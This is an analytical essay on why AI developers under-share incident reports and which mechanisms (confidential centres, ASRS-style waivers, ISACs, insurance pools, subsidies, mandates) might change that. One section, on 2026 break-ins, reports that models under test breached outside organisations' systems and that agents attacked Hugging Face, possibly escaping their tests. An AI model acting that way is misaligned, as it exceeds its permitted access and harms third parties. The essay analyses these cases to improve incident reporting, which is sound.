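A developer's payment towards a testing facility makes the facility more likely to open, but its incident reports contain nothing it doesn't already know. If the centre publishes every report in full, a developer that withholds its own reports can still combine them with the others and see the whole pattern. The contributions in the table have the values shown only because the centre publishes warnings and keeps the reports confidential.

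Sharing incident data can also harm the company that shares it. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) cites event studies in which companies' market values fell after they announced security breaches, and evidence that companies under-report breaches. A report can provide evidence for a lawsuit, and rivals may use it to win customers. An account of how a safeguard failed can help attackers or reveal how a product works.

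The centre that collects incident reports may itself leak them. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a dispute from January 2003, when Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing details of vulnerabilities to third parties. The company feared that potential competitors had received the details, and it cut its ties with CERT.

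Companies may withhold information even without these costs. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. Sharing is free in the model, and neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach. Even so, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing.

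Suppose two developers each want $6 million worth of protection, which can come from their own security work or from work the other shares. If each shares half its work, each spends $4 million and receives $2 million worth from the other. If one stops sharing, the other has to spend the full $6 million. The developer that stopped still receives half of that work, so it spends only $3 million. It saves $1 million because its partner spends $2 million more. If both stop sharing, each spends $6 million.

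Gordon and colleagues also find that enforced sharing always lowers a firm's total expected costs, but doesn't always make the firm more secure. A firm that receives help spends less of its own money, and in one example it cuts back so far that a breach becomes more likely.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms sell competing products, and shared security knowledge makes customers more confident in both. When one firm shares, demand for its rival's product grows and the rival raises its price, which lets the first firm charge more too. But each firm also risks losing customers if news of its own incidents leaks. The firms share some knowledge, but less than would maximise their joint profits. Even that amount would be less than is best once customers' interests are counted.

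An early contribution has different effects in the two models. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, one firm's sharing encourages the other to share. If one firm commits first, it shares more than it would if both chose at once, and both earn higher profits. In Gordon and colleagues' model, when one firm shares, its partner can cut back on its own security work. A reward for going first could therefore start a chain of contributions in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, but would mostly subsidise free riding in Gordon and colleagues' model.

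AI developers could be in either position. A serious accident might frighten customers away from AI, which would give every developer a stake in its rivals' safety. But customers might instead switch to a competitor. Gal-Or and Ghose find that if sharing lowers demand for the other firm's product, neither firm shares anything. The incentive to share also weakens if shared knowledge cuts the rival's cost per sale, because the rival then competes harder on price.

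Both models also assume that firms share truthfully. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) describes members who join threat-intelligence sharing communities to use what others supply, without offering anything valuable themselves. This behavior would not show up in a count of members or reports.

### Protection for pilots who report

The TWA crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report incidents, including their own errors. Analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, look for hazards and send alerts to whoever can fix them. NASA says the system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts and received 8,846 reports, a rate of 6,300 in about three weeks.

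The designers wanted reporting to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots. According to FAA (2021) guidance, the FAA doesn't use the reports in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents, and NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

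People who file a report also gain some protection, because the FAA can waive their penalty if it learns of the violation from another source. The conditions listed by NASA include that the violation was inadvertent, that the person had a clean record for the previous five years and that the report arrived within 10 days. *NASA ASRS reports*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, says that pilots often file to get this waiver.

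This is an early-contributor incentive, and anyone who reports within 10 days can qualify for it, however many others have reported the same hazard. It resembles the bonus that the Purdue students could earn by pledging in the first minute, which worked better than a bonus for the first five people to pledge. Most reports cost the FAA only what it spends on processing them, because it gives up a penalty only when it would otherwise have imposed one.

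The volume of reports shows that people use the system, but NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents it has prevented. NASA does credit the system with contributing to specific changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule.

AI companies couldn't simply copy the arrangement. It protects a pilot's licence, but engineers at AI companies have no licence to lose and may risk their jobs by reporting. A company that faces no fine for a near miss also gains nothing from a waiver of penalties, although it might still value protection from lawsuits.

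### Centres for whole industries

American industries share information about cyberattacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs, which the government began to encourage in 1998. Nineteen technology companies announced an ISAC for their industry in January 2001. InfraGard, a related programme, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to 518 by early January 2001 and more than 6,700 by February 2003, according to figures that Gal-Or and Ghose cite.

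ISAC membership seems to have grown faster than sharing. Gordon and colleagues noted in 2003 that joining an ISAC and reporting to it were both voluntary, and that nothing encouraged full reporting. The little evidence available, which they described as largely anecdotal, suggested minimal sharing among members, as their model predicts. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues judged that ISACs have proved effective in finance, energy and healthcare because they combine governance, reporting systems, coordination and links to government in one trusted body, but did not measure how much each part contributes.

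Insurance can overcome the reluctance to report incidents, because policyholders must describe an incident to get paid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from medicine. The Closed Claims Project pooled insurers' existing records of malpractice claims and used them to develop best practices that helped to sharply reduce deaths.

Insurers could do the same for AI agents, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they build a shared incident database. The lead author works for a company that insures AI risks, so has a commercial interest in the idea. Claims data would also omit near misses that caused no financial loss. Insurers compete, so a data pool among them would face the same free-rider problem. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality* (2023) examines how two insurers that must share data may still have reasons to supply poor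 data.

### What exists for AI

Several public databases already collect AI incidents, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) reviews the main ones. The AI Incident Database gathers cases from the news. MITRE ATLAS, run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation, takes reports of attacks on AI systems from different suppliers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has written a common reporting framework. In July 2025 the framework had no public submission form, but some countries, such as the Netherlands, used it to share information internally.

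A database built from news stories avoids the incentive problem because it needs no cooperation from companies. But it contains only what has already become public, so the near miss that preceded the TWA crash would probably not have appeared in one.

The Frontier Model Forum gives some leading developers a private channel for sharing information. Gekker and colleagues see gaps in who takes part, how deeply the Forum covers security and how systematically its members share operational information. They write that failures one organisation discovers often remain unknown to others until they happen again.

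They therefore propose a dedicated ISAC or similar centre for AI, to share information about incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and defensive lessons. The industry, government and civil society leaders they consulted ranked information sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the areas they considered. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, but does not name the sharing centre as one of them.

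The US government's AI Action Plan also calls for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security. *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that this version would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but leave out the companies that develop frontier models. It proposes including developers and data centre operators. Companies would supply incident reports and details of new attacks, and the government would supply intelligence on who was behind the attacks. Developers can't get this intelligence from each other, so they would have a reason to join even if few competitors had.

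Some laws already require AI developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both laws focus on severe harm, so they might not cover a break-in that occurred during a test and injured nobody, even if other developers could learn a great deal from it.

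### The break-ins of 2026

Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed, on different dates, cases from 2026 in which models under test entered outside organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

A single account of how a test environment turned out to be open to the internet would have been enough for other developers to check their own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, after Anthropic's faulty tests had begun but before Anthropic's disclosure. If Anthropic had recognised and reported a breach in the spring, OpenAI would have had a reason to examine more closely how it confined its agents.

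That might not have prevented the attack. A warning about misconfigured tests helps a developer that has made the same mistake, but not necessarily one whose agents escape the tests on their own. A company also can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Anthropic may have recognised the breaches long after they happened, in which case better monitoring would have helped more than a quicker report.

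A shared store of incident reports could also help trace the cause of an intrusion. The organisation that was attacked can see the damage but may not know its source. The developer has records of what its models did but may not know that they reached a real target. Each report might look minor alone, but together they could identify the cause. The threshold here is two reports, one from each side, so a centre that admitted only developers would receive only one of them.

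Separate disclosures also leave the first company to face the publicity alone. Suppose a developer that admits to a break-in loses $3 million in business if it is the only one, but $1 million if three developers admit to break-ins on the same day. Each would also gain $1.5 million from what it learned from the other two. None would go first, but all three would sign an agreement to search their records and publish together if it took effect only when all had signed.

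### Rewards, legal protection and mandates

A prize for the first company to report a new failure would encourage speed, which matters most when one report is enough for analysts to recognise the failure. It would work badly for failures that analysts recognise only after three cases, because the second and third companies to report would get nothing. Rewarding every report filed within a set time of discovery, as the FAA's waiver in effect does, would keep the incentive for speed without discouraging later reports of the same failure.

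If every report earned the same payment, a company could collect it for trivial incidents, and one that controls its own tests could cheaply produce failures to report. Gordon and colleagues warn that badly designed incentives could encourage security breaches. A centre could pay more for reports that analysts found useful, but it would need people to judge them.

Gordon and colleagues suggest tying payments to results instead. Suppose an incident would cost developer B $10 million, and B's chance of having one each year is 10 percent if developer A shares what it knows and 30 percent if it doesn't. The centre could pay A $1 million a year and charge A $10 million whenever B had an incident. A would break even on average by sharing and lose $2 million a year by withholding. But the centre would have to verify B's losses, and A would have a reason to persuade B not to report them. Gal-Or and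 Ghose propose a similar scheme and concede that a government with enough information to set the payments correctly could order the right amount of security investment directly.

Legal protection, like antitrust relief, acts as a uniform subsidy. In the five-developer example, suppose liability and publicity account for $1.3 million of the $2 million cost of sharing. If confidentiality and a ban on using the reports in court removed that $1.3 million, contributing would be worthwhile for all five developers, whether the rate is known or uncertain. A cash subsidy would have to total more than $6 million to do the same. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, so that people harmed by an incident could still sue on other evidence and would be no worse off than if the developer had not shared the report.

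A mandate works best for incidents that are hard to hide. Suppose reporting costs a company $2 million. If the authorities would discover 80 percent of unreported severe incidents, a fine above $2.5 million makes reporting worthwhile. If they would discover only 5 percent of unreported near misses, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. A fine that large for an event that harmed nobody would be hard to defend, and it would give companies a reason not to look for near misses. Trout and colleagues propose a similar division, with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on ASRS for the rest. They would house the database at NIST, the federal standards agency.

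A centre could also reserve its warnings for developers that contribute. Gekker and colleagues suggest linking reporting requirements to the benefits of taking part. In the five-developer example with a known rate, the first developer to join would still gain only $1.3 million from its $2 million contribution. But the second would gain $4.6 million, because it would receive no warnings if it stayed out, and the fifth would gain $9.5 million. Paying the first developer $0.7 million would then bring in all five, compared with only three when everyone received the warnings. A uniform guarantee would cost $3.3 million.

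Withholding a safety warning from non-contributors could put the public at risk. The centre could send urgent warnings to everyone and keep the detailed analysis for contributors, but the more useful the free warnings are, the less reason anyone has to submit reports in exchange for the analysis.
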